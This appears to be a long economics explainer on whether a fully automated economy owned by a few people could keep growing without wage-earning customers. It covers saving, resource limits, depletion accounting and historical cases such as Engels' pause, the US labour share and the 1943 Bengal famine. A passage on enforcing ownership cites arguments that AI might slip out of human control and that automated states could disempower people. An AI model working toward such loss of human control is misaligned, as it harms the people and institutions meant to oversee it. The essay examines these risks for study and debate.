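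His own example of a satisfied want is lighting. Its price has fallen about 40,000-fold since 1800, and he observes that nobody uses 40,000 times as much light. A reader of the essay looked up the figure and put the increase at about 13,000-fold per head. If that is right, spending on light per head fell by about two thirds even as people used far more of it. Real GDP growth counts quantities, so an industry's share of spending can shrink without its output falling. Ten owners would be more likely than a whole population to run out of things they want, but the rivalry and wish for longer life that Trammell describes could keep even a few people buying.

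cousin_it (2026) argues in *An AI economy won't need humans to provide demand*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that owners do not need customers who have no money. Lions would eat anyone's spare food, but they would give little in return. If A and B gave the other 998 people $20m to spend on household goods, the money would come back to A and B, but the $20m of goods would be gone. GDP would rise only if the machines had been idle. Otherwise, the owners would have $20m less output to consume or invest in new robots.

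Economists also disagree about whether owners' saving would lead to more investment. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, models AI that shifts income to owners who save a lot. Their saving lowers interest rates over time, and the economy can then sustain a permanently larger stock of machines. But reaching that state requires a period of optimism in which investors value AI firms highly, even if those valuations later fall. Rungcharoenkitkul (2026), in *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, is closer to Ford's view. It argues that automation raises investment's share of output, which may leave too small a consumer market to reward further innovation in AI.

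So far, AI has added to demand. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate that building data centres had raised American GDP by only about 0.3 per cent, because most of the equipment is imported and imports do not count towards GDP. Including the extra spending by shareholders as share prices rose, the effect was about 0.6 per cent. This raised interest rates, whereas in Imas's trap they fall. But in Fornaro and Wolf's model, rates also rise at first, while firms are investing heavily, and fall only later, as workers' spending weakens.

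Labour's share has not yet fallen far enough to test the objection. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, found that AI's effects on the American labour market were small and mixed. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, consider growth of 4 to 5 per cent a year a reasonable expectation for the next 10 to 15 years.

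## Can an economy with almost no human customers keep itself going?

Even if the owners in the two-owner economy always bought whatever their machines made, so that demand never failed, the economy could still run down. Machines wear out, and somebody has to save enough to replace them. Mines and power stations use up ore, fuel and land. A and B also stay owners only while somebody enforces their claims against the 998 people who own nothing.

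### Who pays for the next machines?

A and B replace their machines out of profits. In real countries, workers do part of the saving, often for retirement, so a collapse in wages could also cut investment. The economists Seth Benzell, Larry Kotlikoff, Guillermo Lagarda and Jeffrey Sachs worked out the consequences in *Robots Are Us* (2015). Benzell drew partly on Isaac Asimov's novel *The Caves of Steel*, in which robots do nearly all the work and growth stalls because the government doesn't invest in further automation.

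As Imas explains, everyone in the model lives for two periods of 30 to 40 years. People work and save in the first period, then live on their savings in the second and leave nothing to their children. The capital stock at any time is therefore what the previous generation saved while young.

The economy produces two goods, corn and prayers. Corn represents mass-produced goods, which firms make with capital and computer code. Prayers represent services that only people can provide, such as therapy or spiritual guidance. Some workers can write code or provide prayers, while the others can only provide prayers.

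If 70 per cent of code survives into the next period instead of none, workers benefit at first. New code is worth more, so firms bid up coders' pay, the young save more and the capital stock grows. But old code piles up. If coders went on writing 10 units per period, the stock would rise from 10 units to 33, and firms would pay less for each new unit. Kotlikoff, in *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, describes young programmers as competing with dead ones. For example, nobody has needed to hire a programmer to beat people at chess since IBM's Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997.

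Coders then move into prayers, which lowers pay there too. The young save less, so the next generation has less capital to work with and earns even less. In the simulation, where the young save a fifth of their income, national income first rises by 7.8 per cent and then falls to 4.2 per cent below its starting point. The capital stock falls by 65 per cent, wages by 25 per cent and people's long-run welfare by 16.5 per cent. If the young save 85 per cent instead, the same improvement in code leaves people permanently better off, because they save enough to maintain the capital stock.

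*Robots* (Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda, 2015) reduces the argument to a few formulas. Firms make a single good, either with workers and ordinary machines or with robots alone. As robots improve, capital shifts to them from the machines that workers use, as in Trammell's example of factories and workshops, and the wage falls. The young save a fixed fraction of their pay, and all capital wears out within a generation.

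The table applies their formulas to an economy with a capital exponent of 0.4, where the young save half their pay. At first, each unit invested in robots returns 1.5 units a generation later. Every quantity starts at 100.

| Improvement in robots | Wage | GDP for the first generation | Capital stock after that | GDP after that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 times | 63 | 122 | 63 | 90 |
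| 8 times | 25 | 357 | 25 | 100 |
| 1,000 times | 1 | 42,900 | 1 | 429 |

If robots become twice as productive, GDP rises by 22 per cent for one generation and then settles 10 per cent below its original level. If they become 1,000 times as productive, GDP settles at more than four times its original level, even though wages and the capital stock both fall by 99 per cent. A shrinking stock of machines can therefore support a growing GDP if the remaining machines improve enough.

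Most of that GDP goes to retired people, who consume ten times as much as before, while the young consume a hundredth as much. By the paper's measure of lifetime welfare, this is as bad as losing about two thirds of consumption in both halves of life. With these numbers, better robots make later generations better off only if the young save more than two thirds of their pay.

Sachs and his co-authors also show that a government could prevent the loss by taxing retired people's returns and giving the money to the young to replace their lost wages. When robots become twice as productive, a 37 per cent tax is enough. The young then save as much as before, GDP stays 22 per cent higher, and a retired person still gets 2.26 units for each unit saved, up from 1.5 before.

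The decline in *Robots Are Us* depends on the assumption that people spend everything before they die. If families planned for their descendants, they would save more as capital became scarce and its return rose. Kotlikoff thinks few families behave that way, and points to the public debts and environmental damage that older generations leave behind.

But a few owners who reinvest their profits, as A and B do, can replace the machines that everyone else's savings used to pay for. Edhan and Hellman's "breakaway" is the point at which owners can do this without help from workers. *Robots Are Us* therefore describes a danger for an economy that loses its wages before it has enough owners who reinvest. Imas adds that the decline would take decades, giving pension funds and governments time to respond.

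An economy must also replace its skills as long as some work requires people. Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026), in *Immiserizing Automation*, model careers in which junior jobs lead to more productive ones. Automating the junior jobs delays earnings until later in life, so fewer people enter these careers and the economy eventually has fewer experienced workers. If the automation saved firms little money, long-run output falls. Under full automation this problem disappears because machines could do the senior jobs too.

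### How fast can machines copy themselves?

Owners who save enough still need materials and energy. In the growth formula used earlier, the economy grows faster when each machine produces more. In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, Trammell (2026) looks to biology for an upper limit on this growth rate. Octopuses can multiply about 250,000-fold in a year. Trammell treats this as a low estimate of what robots could eventually do, because evolution has not optimised octopuses for fast reproduction, and because each egg has to grow into an octopus on its own, whereas robots could come from a long chain of specialised factories.

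A one-kilogram machine that multiplied at that rate would outweigh the Earth in under five years, so the rate could not last. Octopuses also depend on food that other living things have produced, and most of their young die. The comparison is evidence that matter can assemble into complex machines very quickly, but it doesn't show where the matter and energy would come from. Trammell acknowledges that octopuses reach this rate only if they have enough resources. He sees about a 1 in 3 chance that something in fixed supply, such as raw materials or natural beaches, will permanently hold back GDP before growth has risen more than tenfold.

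Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, has estimated these limits for machines like today's. Binder (2026) points out in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that mining is only about 1 per cent of output, so even a large rise in its cost would slow the economy little. As miners turned to poorer deposits, they would need two to three times as much equipment per tonne of copper, nickel, lead and zinc. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, this would cut the maximum growth rate from about 0.79 a year to 0.77, adding roughly a week to a doubling time of ten and a half months. Rarer metals could be harder to supply. One reader calculated that extracting today's quantities of gold and silver from ordinary rock would cost more than the entire economy produces, although manufacturers would presumably use less of both.

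Fuel is a more serious constraint. People have already extracted about half of all recoverable oil, and building the machines and structures for an economy four times as large would use up most of the rest. Coal is plentiful, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. An economy that switched to solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants could keep growing, but at today's costs it would take closer to two years than one to double.

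Energy also matters because every other industry uses it. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* compares industries by their payback time, which is how long an industry's equipment takes to produce enough to replace itself and everything its suppliers used. If the payback time for energy were two years, the whole economy could double no faster than about every 17 months, a growth rate of 0.5 a year. With current technology, energy sets the tightest limit of this kind.

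Land would become a limit if growth continued. If factories, mines and solar farms cover 1 per cent of a country and the area needed per unit of output stays the same, the seventh doubling of output would take more land than the country has. Binder expects technology to change long before then, since AI minds would outnumber human ones within a few doublings.

An economy can sustain itself even if its growth is limited, since A and B could build only enough robots to replace the ones that wear out. They could do this indefinitely if the sun or another lasting source supplied the energy and the factories recycled their metal, but not if the machines depended on a resource that ran out before the owners found a substitute.

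### What the accounts do with a mine that is running out

GDP can grow while a country uses up its natural wealth. Capitals Coalition's *A new lens of prosperity* describes how a country that extracts its resources quickly has high GDP now but leaves less for later generations.

Suppose the ore that A digs up each year is worth $25m in the ground. GDP is still $200m, because the price of the steel includes the value of the ore. The owners consume $40m of the $90m net domestic product and add the other $50m to their machines. They also have $25m less ore at the end of each year, so their wealth rises by $25m a year rather than $50m.

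If the ore used each year were worth $60m, their wealth would fall by $10m. The stock of machines and GDP would both still grow by 5 per cent until the ore ran short.

Under the 2008 System of National Accounts, statisticians recorded depletion among "other changes in the volume of assets", a category that also covers losses from events such as earthquakes (Singh, 2025). Depletion reduced the mine's value on the balance sheet but not anyone's income. The 2025 system treats depletion as a cost of production, like depreciation. This lowers net domestic product from $90m to $65m in the first example. In the second, it falls from $90m to $30m, which is less than the owners consume.

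GDP does not change, because it leaves out depletion just as it leaves out depreciation. According to the OECD's *Volume measures, time series, quarterly estimates and recording natural resources*, statistical offices should report net domestic product growth alongside GDP growth. Changemakr Asia reports that the UN Statistical Commission called net domestic product growth the "conceptually preferred measure of economic growth" and that governments aim to adopt the changes by 2029 or 2030.

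The value of ore still in the ground is hard to estimate because much of it isn't sold until it has been mined. A draft of the OECD guidance lists this as one of the main practical problems. In slides from the IMF's *Session 2 Recent updates to the SNA and BPM* (2026), economists approximate depletion by subtracting the extractive industry's entire profit after depreciation. Doing this for A, whose machines account for half of the economy's wear, would mean subtracting $45m instead of $25m, because much of A's profit is a return on its machines. Even with a perfect estimate of depletion, burning coal in a power station would lower the net figure by the value of the coal but not by the cost of a warmer climate.

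### Who enforces ownership?

A and B own the machines because courts, police officers and land registries recognise their claims. Those institutions currently depend on people who earn wages and pay taxes, nearly all of whom would lose their stake in the economy under full automation.

Ben Thompson, in Stratechery, doubts that the owners could keep their position. He finds it implausible that an AI able to do everything would remain under human control, governed by "property laws as commonly understood in 2025", and thinks people would more likely lose control of it. If the economy did head towards abundance, he expects society's idea of property to change considerably.

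Trammell and Patel, whose essay Thompson was answering, worry that property could become more secure. If owners used AI to make the world more stable, or to control how their descendants used their wealth, wars and spendthrift heirs might no longer break up large fortunes. They think a steep global tax on capital is essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme.

The 998's ability to change the law would depend on whether the state still needed them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that institutions have served people reasonably well largely because they needed people to function. Governments needed citizens' taxes, so they had reason to educate people and protect their earnings. They also needed soldiers and police officers, who could refuse an order or let a government fall. Officials and judges applied the law with some discretion.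 Even dictators had to consider the possibility of protest and revolution as a last resort.

AI could weaken each of these links without anyone intending it. A government that taxes machine profits has less reason to care about people's skills or votes. Automated police and armies would not refuse orders, and AI surveillance could prevent a protest before it began. Laws drafted and interpreted by machines might become too complex for people to challenge. Competition would probably push governments and firms in this direction, since those that insisted on human control would fall behind. Binder describes the same risk for states that no longer need taxpayers or soldiers, and warns that automation "could make every state a petrostate".

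Some countries, which political scientists call rentier states, already live mainly on oil revenue. Their governments tax citizens little, and Kulveit and colleagues note that this tends to reduce people's involvement in politics. These governments can also use their wealth to keep the army and the elite loyal. This is good evidence that accountability weakens when a state doesn't need its people's taxes, but weaker evidence about full automation, because even an oil state needs human soldiers and officials.

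Public ownership of some of the machines would give everyone a stake in the system. Imas proposes a dividend fund whose shares could not be sold, so that nobody could lose theirs through debt or fraud. Kulveit and colleagues see a problem with any plan that relies on the state to share out the income. If people depended on the state for their income but the state did not depend on them, it would have economic power over them. The plan would protect people only as long as the government chose to honour it.

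However, their argument assumes that technological progress will continue without interruption, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for this assumption. People would still build the power lines, staff the ministries and vote during much of the transition, and Binder estimates that output would take several years to double at first. During those years, workers could strike and voters could change who owns the machines. But Binder also thinks a lasting halt is unlikely, because any country that allowed the robots would soon be much richer than its neighbours. If output doubled every year, a country with a two-year lead would produce four times as much as its rival, including weapons.

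The economy could survive a change of owners. If the 998 passed a law transferring the machines to a public fund, the machines could go on producing $200m a year. A long fight over ownership would do more damage. If A and B used $30m of their $160m of robots as guards instead of factory workers, GDP would still be $200m, but the productive machines would grow by only 2 per cent a year instead of 5.

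### Reproducing the machines and feeding the people

A fully automated economy can replace its machines, live within its resources and protect its owners without providing for most of its population. In von Neumann's model, by contrast, the economy has to feed its workers to reproduce itself.

Supporting the 998 would not cost the owners much. Giving each of them $10,000 of household goods a year would take about $10m, or 5 per cent of GDP. If A and B went on consuming the same amount, this would lower growth from 5 to 4 per cent. On Binder's figures for the real economy, a country could devote half its output to people and still double its production every 20 months.

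The owners could also support people without sustaining the economy. If they gave away all their output as household goods, each of the 998 would receive about $200,000 in the first year, but output would then shrink by 11 per cent a year.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes for people in an economy that no longer needs them. In one, they live well on dividends or public payments, but have less and less say over what the economy produces. In the other, they struggle to meet basic needs while GDP grows, because machines outbid them for land and energy, or because firms stop maintaining the supply chains that people rely on.

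## Has output grown without wages before?

No country has ever been fully automated, but British output grew for decades while pay lagged far behind. American workers' share of output has shrunk since about 2000. In some countries GDP is a poor guide to what residents earn. In Bengal in 1943, people starved because their work no longer paid for food.

### Britain between 1780 and 1840

In 1845 Friedrich Engels published an account of working-class life in England that accused industrialists of growing rich on their workers' misery. The economic historian Robert Allen named this period of slow wage growth after him in *Engels' pause* (2009), which compared the standard estimates and found that output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage rose by 12 per cent. Wages did not grow between 1800 and 1830, when the new industries first became large enough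 to affect the whole economy. Labour's share of national income fell from about 60 per cent in the late eighteenth century to about half by the middle of the nineteenth, while the share going to profits rose from 20 per cent to more than 40.

Pay then caught up. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and the real wage by 123 per cent, and by 1900 labour's share of income was back where it had started.

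Allen explains both phases with one model. New technology made factories, railways and city housing more worthwhile, but Britain did not have enough capital to build them quickly. Since firms could not easily use workers in place of capital, the shortage pushed the return on capital from about 10 per cent a year to more than 20. Owners saved part of their profits, so investment rose as profits did. By about 1850 the capital stock had caught up with the technology, and after that rising productivity raised wages too. Rapid population growth delayed the rise in wages, because investors also had to equip the new workers. When Allen runs the model without rapid population growth, wages hardly lag behind output.

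The recovery in wages depended on machines that needed people to run them. Once owners had built enough of these machines, workers became the scarce input and their pay rose. If robots ran the new machines, as in the two-owner economy, more investment would not make workers scarce.

Economic historians still argue about how large the gap was. Nicholas Crafts, whose output estimates Allen had used, revisited the question with newer data in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (2020). He calculated that Allen's method should have given a 39 per cent rise in output per worker, and that the newer data give 38 per cent. He also adjusted the same money wages for inflation in two ways.

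| Estimate for 1780 to 1840 | Output per worker | Real wage |
|---|---|---|
| Allen | +46% | +12% |
| Crafts, using the prices of what workers bought | +38% | +21% |
| Crafts, using the prices of everything Britain produced | +38% | +44% |

The last two rows differ because the price of cotton cloth and other exports fell quickly, while workers spent much of their pay on other things. The second row is the better guide to living standards. But labour's share compares pay with the value of what the country produces, so it depends on the third row. On that basis Crafts finds that labour's share hardly changed, at 57 per cent in 1780 and 59 per cent in 1840. Profits rose from 17 per cent of income in 1770 to 31 per cent in 1860, but most of that rise was matched by a fall in landowners' share, from 22 to 8.5 per cent.

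If Crafts is right, Engels' pause is closer to a case of workers keeping their share of the economy while the things they need become expensive compared with the things machines make. That makes it a poor example of machines taking income from workers. Barnett's warning about AI bidding up the price of farmland describes a more extreme case of necessities becoming expensive.

Other researchers think there was almost no pause. Crafts reports two estimates of real wage growth between 1780 and 1840, 46.5 per cent and 35 per cent, and sees no good reason to prefer either. Allen argues that the higher series, by the economic historian Gregory Clark, relies on a flawed index of consumer prices, and that even Clark's figures show a pause.

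Britain's growth was also slow compared with most forecasts for AI. Output per worker grew by less than 0.4 per cent a year in the six decades after 1770. Steam power added almost nothing to productivity before 1830 and had its greatest effect nearly a century after James Watt's patent. The population grew by more than 1 per cent a year, over twice the rate the older economy could have sustained without falling wages. Crafts estimates that in the older economy the additional people would have cut real wages by about a quarter by 1820. Instead wages rose slightly, which he considers a good result.

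Average wages don't show what happened to people whose whole job a machine could do. Handloom weavers gained at first, because spinning machines produced cheap yarn for them to weave. Their weekly pay rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805. Then the power loom spread, and by 1830 their pay had fallen 73 per cent, back to 75 pence. Their numbers fell from 240,000 in 1820 to 43,000 in 1850. This is the nearest thing in the British record to wages collapsing while an industry modernised. But the rest of the economy was still creating work, and the number of lower-middle-class families more than doubled between 1798 and 1846. Under full automation, displaced workers would have no other occupation to enter.

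### The American labour share in 2026

The clearest current case is the United States. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published on 3 September, put labour's share of output at 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. That widely reported figure is now out of date, because the government revised its national accounts at the end of September. In early November, the index in *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database, implied a second-quarter share of about 53.4 per cent. The Bureau's 8 December release put the third-quarter share at 52.7 per cent, a new record low.

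Pay has not fallen along with the share. Hourly pay rose by 0.7 per cent after inflation in the year to the third quarter, while output per hour rose by 2.4 per cent.

According to *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, workers' share of output stayed close to 63 per cent for much of the late twentieth century and began a sustained decline in the early 2000s. A drop from 63 to 53 per cent leaves hourly pay 16 per cent lower than if workers had kept their old share of the same output.

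The post tests whether the decline in the labour share since the pandemic is something new. Before 2000 the share usually rose in a recession, fell during the recovery and rose again late in the expansion. After the recessions of 2001 and 2008 it fell further and did not fully recover. The path since 2020 looks more like the older pattern so far, although the late rise has not yet come. The economists also found that the fall in the payroll share (wages and salaries without benefits) came entirely from within industries, not from activity moving towards industries that pay out less of their income to workers. They conclude there is little evidence of a break with the past. Their method can show when and where the share fell, but it cannot identify the cause.

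Few of the proposed causes involve AI. Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Fortune that the productivity gains behind the record low in workers' share of income largely predate the AI boom and came from a decade of ordinary automation, cost-cutting and capital spending (Roytburg 2026, *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*). The Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* attributes slow wage growth to policies that weakened workers' bargaining position, such as the erosion of the minimum wage, rather than to technology. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Estimating the US labor share* summarises research on more than 50 countries that traced about half of the decline in workers' share to cheaper capital goods, especially computers.

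### Why other figures are nearer 60 per cent

Estimates of labour's share vary because statisticians measure both labour income and output in different ways. The official quarterly figure covers only non-farm businesses, which produce about three quarters of American GDP. It leaves out government, charities, farms and the rent that homeowners notionally pay themselves. Leaving out government lowers the measured share, because public services are valued at what they cost to provide and so show almost no profit.

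The agency splits the mixed income of the self-employed between labour and capital by assuming that they earn the same per hour as employees. For 17 quarters in the 1980s, this gave the odd result that the self-employed were making a loss on their capital. One group of researchers cited by the agency attributed about a third of the measured decline in labour's share to this method.

| Measure | What counts as pay | What it is divided by | Latest figure |
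|---|---|---|---|
| Official quarterly series | Employees' pay and benefits, plus estimated pay of the self-employed | Output of non-farm businesses | 52.7% (third quarter of 2026) |
| Penn World Table | The same, for the whole economy | GDP | 56.8% (2023) |
| Employees only, gross | Employees' pay and benefits | All domestic income | 50.4% (second quarter of 2026) |
| Employees only, net | Employees' pay and benefits | Private income after depreciation and taxes on business | 68.3% (second quarter of 2026) |

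In the Penn World Table, an international database that economists often use to compare countries, labour's share of American GDP fell from 63.7 per cent in 2000 to 59.2 per cent in 2019 (FRED, *Share of Labour Compensation in GDP at Current National Prices*, 2026). Tabarrok and the Anthropic model start from a round figure of 60 per cent, which comes partly from measures like this one.

The last two rows come from DiSalvo and York's *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income* (2026), published by the Tax Foundation, a think tank. They argue that people wrongly count everything outside labour's share as income for owners. Nearly 17 cents of every dollar of gross income covers depreciation, and about 10 cents more goes to taxes on production and company profits. Employees receive 68.3 per cent of what remains, close to the 69 per cent of the late 1940s but below the 75 per cent of the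 1970s. Owners receive between 22.6 and 31.7 per cent, depending on how much unincorporated business income is counted as theirs.

Measuring income net is a useful correction, but owners gained on that measure too. Income that plainly belongs to capital rose from 17 per cent of the net total in 2000 to 22.6 per cent now. If wages disappeared, their share of both the gross and the net total would be zero.

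Some of the remaining decline comes from how income is classified. In *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, the economist Jared Bernstein cites an estimate by Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick that about a third of the fall in the corporate labour share comes from owners of firms such as medical and legal practices. Tax rules encourage these owners to take pay for their work as profit. Bernstein still thinks the other two thirds reflect a real loss of bargaining power. Whichever measure is right, American workers receive more than half of net income, so the US is an example of a slow decline in the labour share rather than a collapse.

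### Where GDP and residents' incomes part

GDP counts what producers make inside a country's borders, even if the income belongs to people elsewhere. If A lived abroad, the two-owner economy would still have a GDP of $200m, but half of its income would go abroad.

Ireland has the best-known gap of this kind. Its GDP grew by about a quarter in 2015, largely because a few multinational companies moved patents and other intellectual property there. The profits from those assets became part of Irish output, although most Irish residents neither did the work nor owned the companies. Ireland's Central Statistics Office now also publishes modified gross national income, which subtracts the income that Ireland owes to foreigners, the depreciation of foreign-owned intellectual property and leased aircraft, and the profits of companies that have moved little more than their headquarters to Ireland.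 In 2023 it was about €290bn, while GDP was about €510bn.

Irish workers are nevertheless well paid, and the government taxes the multinationals' profits. Ireland therefore resembles Trammell's Italians, who receive a small share of a large total. It shows that GDP can jump without a matching change in local pay, but pay there has not collapsed.

Equatorial Guinea is closer to that. Oil discoveries in the 1990s raised its GDP per head to roughly the level of central European countries such as Hungary by the mid-2000s. Yet a national survey in 2006 found that about three quarters of the population lived below the poverty line. Oil platforms need few workers, many of them foreign, and the ruling family controlled much of the revenue. This is the nearest modern parallel to an economy where a few people own the asset that produces nearly all the income. However, most of its people were already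 poor before the oil came, so the country is an example of growth that didn't reach most households, rather than of wages falling as output rose.

US GDP has recently left out income that Americans receive. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) traces the gap to the chip designer Nvidia, which pays factories abroad to make its products. Suppose Nvidia pays $10,000 for a chip and sells it for $40,000 to a foreign company, which builds it into a server and sells the server to an American data centre for $50,000. Statisticians add $50,000 of investment and subtract $50,000 of imports, so the sale adds nothing to GDP. But $30,000 of the price is value that Nvidia added in America. It should count as an export but doesn't, because customs officials only record goods that cross the American border.

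The usual explanation for why data centres have raised American GDP so little, which Furman also gives, is that most of the equipment is imported. Epoch AI finds that much of the value of those imports comes from work done in America. It estimates that official figures have understated annual GDP growth by about 0.3 percentage points over the past year, and that the error could approach two points by the end of 2028 if Nvidia keeps growing at its current pace. The Bureau of Economic Analysis confirmed Epoch's account. Under international rules, Nvidia's sales of chips made overseas should count as American exports, but the bureau has not adopted those rules, partly because critics objected to classing foreign-made goods that way. Taiwan follows the rules, so Nvidia's contribution appears in no country's GDP.

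The income approach does count this output, because Nvidia's staff and shareholders report what they earn. Most of the missing output is profit, so the official labour share is slightly too high. The official series divides pay by output measured from the spending side, so it includes the wages of Nvidia's employees but not most of the value they helped create. Adding about $120bn of missing output, Epoch AI's rough figure for 2025, would lower the labour share of 52.7 per cent by about a quarter of a point. The error is small, but it comes from production with enormous profits and few workers, which an AI boom expands.

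### Bengal in 1943

In these cases pay lagged behind output, or had never been high. In Bengal, then a province of British India, the value of people's work collapsed within months. Official investigators estimated that the famine of 1943 killed about 1.5 million people, and later estimates range from 2 to 3 million.

The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that a general shortage of food did not explain the famines he studied. People eat what they can grow, buy or receive, and Sen called what a person can lawfully obtain in these ways their entitlement. A landless farm labourer has only work to exchange for food. Sen estimated that Bengal's food supply in 1943 was only about 5 per cent below the average of the previous five years, and 13 per cent higher than in 1941, when there was no famine.

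Prices, however, had risen sharply. Wartime spending poured money into Calcutta, and traders and worried households hoarded grain. A maund of rice (about 37 kilograms) cost 13 or 14 rupees in December 1942 and 37 rupees the following August. Farm wages rose far less. If a labourer's pay had risen by a quarter over those months, a day's work would have bought less than half as much rice as before. Fishermen, craftsmen and barbers suffered too, because their customers spent what they had on food. Sharecroppers, who were paid with a share of the rice crop, died in much smaller numbers.

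Sen's supply figures are the weakest part of his case. The crop statistics for Bengal were rough official forecasts, and Peter Bowbrick, an agricultural economist, accused him of misreading them and missing a severe shortage. The historian Mark Tauger later drew attention to a fungal disease that struck the rice harvest of late 1942. At two research stations, many varieties yielded less than half as much as a year earlier. A cyclone had also damaged the crop, and Japan's conquest of Burma had cut off imports. If the whole harvest failed as badly as the crops at those stations, rice was expensive mainly because there was too little of it.

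Test plots are a small sample, though, and nobody can now measure what farmers harvested across the whole province. The disagreement is about why rice became so expensive, and it does not affect Sen's observation about who starved. People with land, savings or protected wartime jobs could still buy rice, while those with only their labour to sell could not. The 998 would be in the labourers' position if they had no land and the owners gave them nothing. Bengal is evidence of how quickly a fall in the buying power of wages can kill, but its economy was not growing, so it does not show that output can rise at the same time.

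### Employers still needed workers

Growth and pay can therefore separate for a long time, as they have for about 25 years in the United States and, on Allen's figures, did for more than 50 years in Britain. But in every case somebody still needed human labour. British factory owners eventually had to compete for workers, Nvidia needs engineers, oil companies need crews, and even in Bengal landowners needed labourers for the next harvest. Under full automation employers would have no such need, so past separations are a poor guide to how long a future one might last.

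## What does a growth rate mean when robots make almost everything?

In the two-owner economy, output of steel, robots and household goods all grows by 5 per cent a year, so GDP does too. Real economies make millions of products whose output grows at different rates, so GDP growth is an average that depends on how much weight statisticians give each product. The choice of weights would matter far more under full automation, when some goods might become a million times more plentiful while others barely changed.

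### Apples, oranges and transistors

BEA's *Estimating Methods* explains the official American calculation with two kinds of fruit.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Apples | 10 at $0.20 | 20 at $0.25 |
| Oranges | 30 at $0.10 | 20 at $0.20 |
| Total spending | $5 | $9 |

Spending rises by 80 per cent, but much of that comes from higher prices. At year 1 prices, the second year's fruit would cost $6, so the quantity of fruit has grown by 20 per cent. Weighting each fruit's growth by its share of spending gives the same answer. Apples take 40 per cent of spending and double, while oranges take 60 per cent and fall by a third:

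0.4 × 100% − 0.6 × 33.3% = 20%

At year 2 prices, the first year's fruit would cost $8.50 and the second year's $9, which is growth of only 6 per cent. Growth is lower at these prices because people bought fewer oranges, which count for more now that their price has doubled. BEA multiplies the two growth ratios and takes the square root, which gives growth of 12.7 per cent. It repeats the calculation for every pair of neighbouring years and multiplies the results together, a procedure economists call chaining.

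Until 1996 BEA valued every year's output at the prices of a single base year. In a comment on Trammell's *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (2025), the physicist Jess Riedel gave an example of how badly this can distort the total. A transistor cost about $1,000 in 1949, and factories now make almost a billion trillion of them a year. At 1949 prices, one year's transistors would be worth about a trillion trillion dollars, far more than everything else people have ever produced. Recent prices avoid this problem because they reflect what people pay for one more transistor today.

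The growth rate also weights investment goods by their share of GDP. Robots make up 80 per cent of GDP in the two-owner economy, so if robot output grew by 50 per cent in a year and the output of household goods did not change, GDP would grow by 40 per cent.

### Weights follow the money

Suppose workers are 90 per cent of the population and buy different goods from owners. In one year the quantity of workers' goods shrinks by 10 per cent and the quantity of owners' goods grows by 20 per cent.

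| Weights | Workers' goods | Owners' goods | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| By spending, if workers do 60% of it | 60% | 40% | +2% |
| By spending, if workers do 30% of it | 30% | 70% | +11% |
| By number of people | 90% | 10% | −7% |

Each good changes in the same way in every row. Measured growth is higher in the second row only because workers have less money, so their losses count for less.

As wages approach zero, the weight in GDP of what wage earners buy also approaches zero. Suppose A and B give the other 998 people 5 per cent of GDP, as kinds of food and clothing that nobody else buys. If production of these stopped completely in a year when all other output grew by 10 per cent, GDP would still grow by 4.5 per cent.

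Spending in the United States may already be shifting in this direction. Pringle (2026), in *The richest 20% are the only ones powering the U.S. economy*, reports estimates by Mark Zandi, chief economist at Moody's Analytics, that the richest fifth of households account for 60 per cent of personal spending, up from 50 per cent before the internet bubble of the late 1990s. In the year to early 2026, their spending rose by 4 per cent after inflation, while everyone else's did not rise at all. Total spending therefore grew by about 2.4 per cent, but the average growth rate was 0.8 per cent when counting each household equally.

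Those shares are uncertain. A Bloomberg column republished by Advisor Perspectives (2026) compares Zandi's figures with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' household survey, which puts the richest fifth at 38.3 per cent of spending. With that share, the growth figure would be 1.5 per cent instead of 2.4. According to the Minneapolis Fed, Moody's estimates how much each income group saves and counts the rest of its disposable income as spending, which critics consider improper. But the Bureau's survey probably misses many rich people. Researchers at the Dallas Fed found that the top fifth earned about 47 per cent of income in that survey and 60 per cent in another survey that covers affluent households better. The true share of spending probably lies between the Bureau's estimate and Moody's.

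Statisticians can also give each household the same weight when measuring growth. Aitken and Weale (2020), in *A Democratic Measure of Household Income Growth*, did this for Britain by averaging the growth rates of households' real incomes, so that a 1 per cent rise for a cleaner counts as much as a 1 per cent rise for a banker. Between 2005/6 and 2015/16, real income after housing costs grew by 0.20 per cent a year on this measure and by 0.52 per cent on the usual one. Martin (2025), in *Democratic Aggregation*, found that equal weighting also raised measured American consumer price inflation by between 0.08 and 0.19 percentage points a year from 2002 to 2021, because prices rose faster for households that spent less.

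These gaps are much smaller than the 18-point difference between the last two rows of the table. The gaps would widen if owners' and workers' incomes moved in opposite directions for years.

### An invention that lowers growth

Even if everyone had the same income, a growth rate could mislead. In his August 2026 essay, Trammell shows why, using the example of an economy that at first produces only food. Food output grows by 5 per cent a year, so GDP does too. Then someone invents the string quartet. Once concerts are established, their number grows by only 1 per cent a year, while food output keeps growing by 5 per cent.

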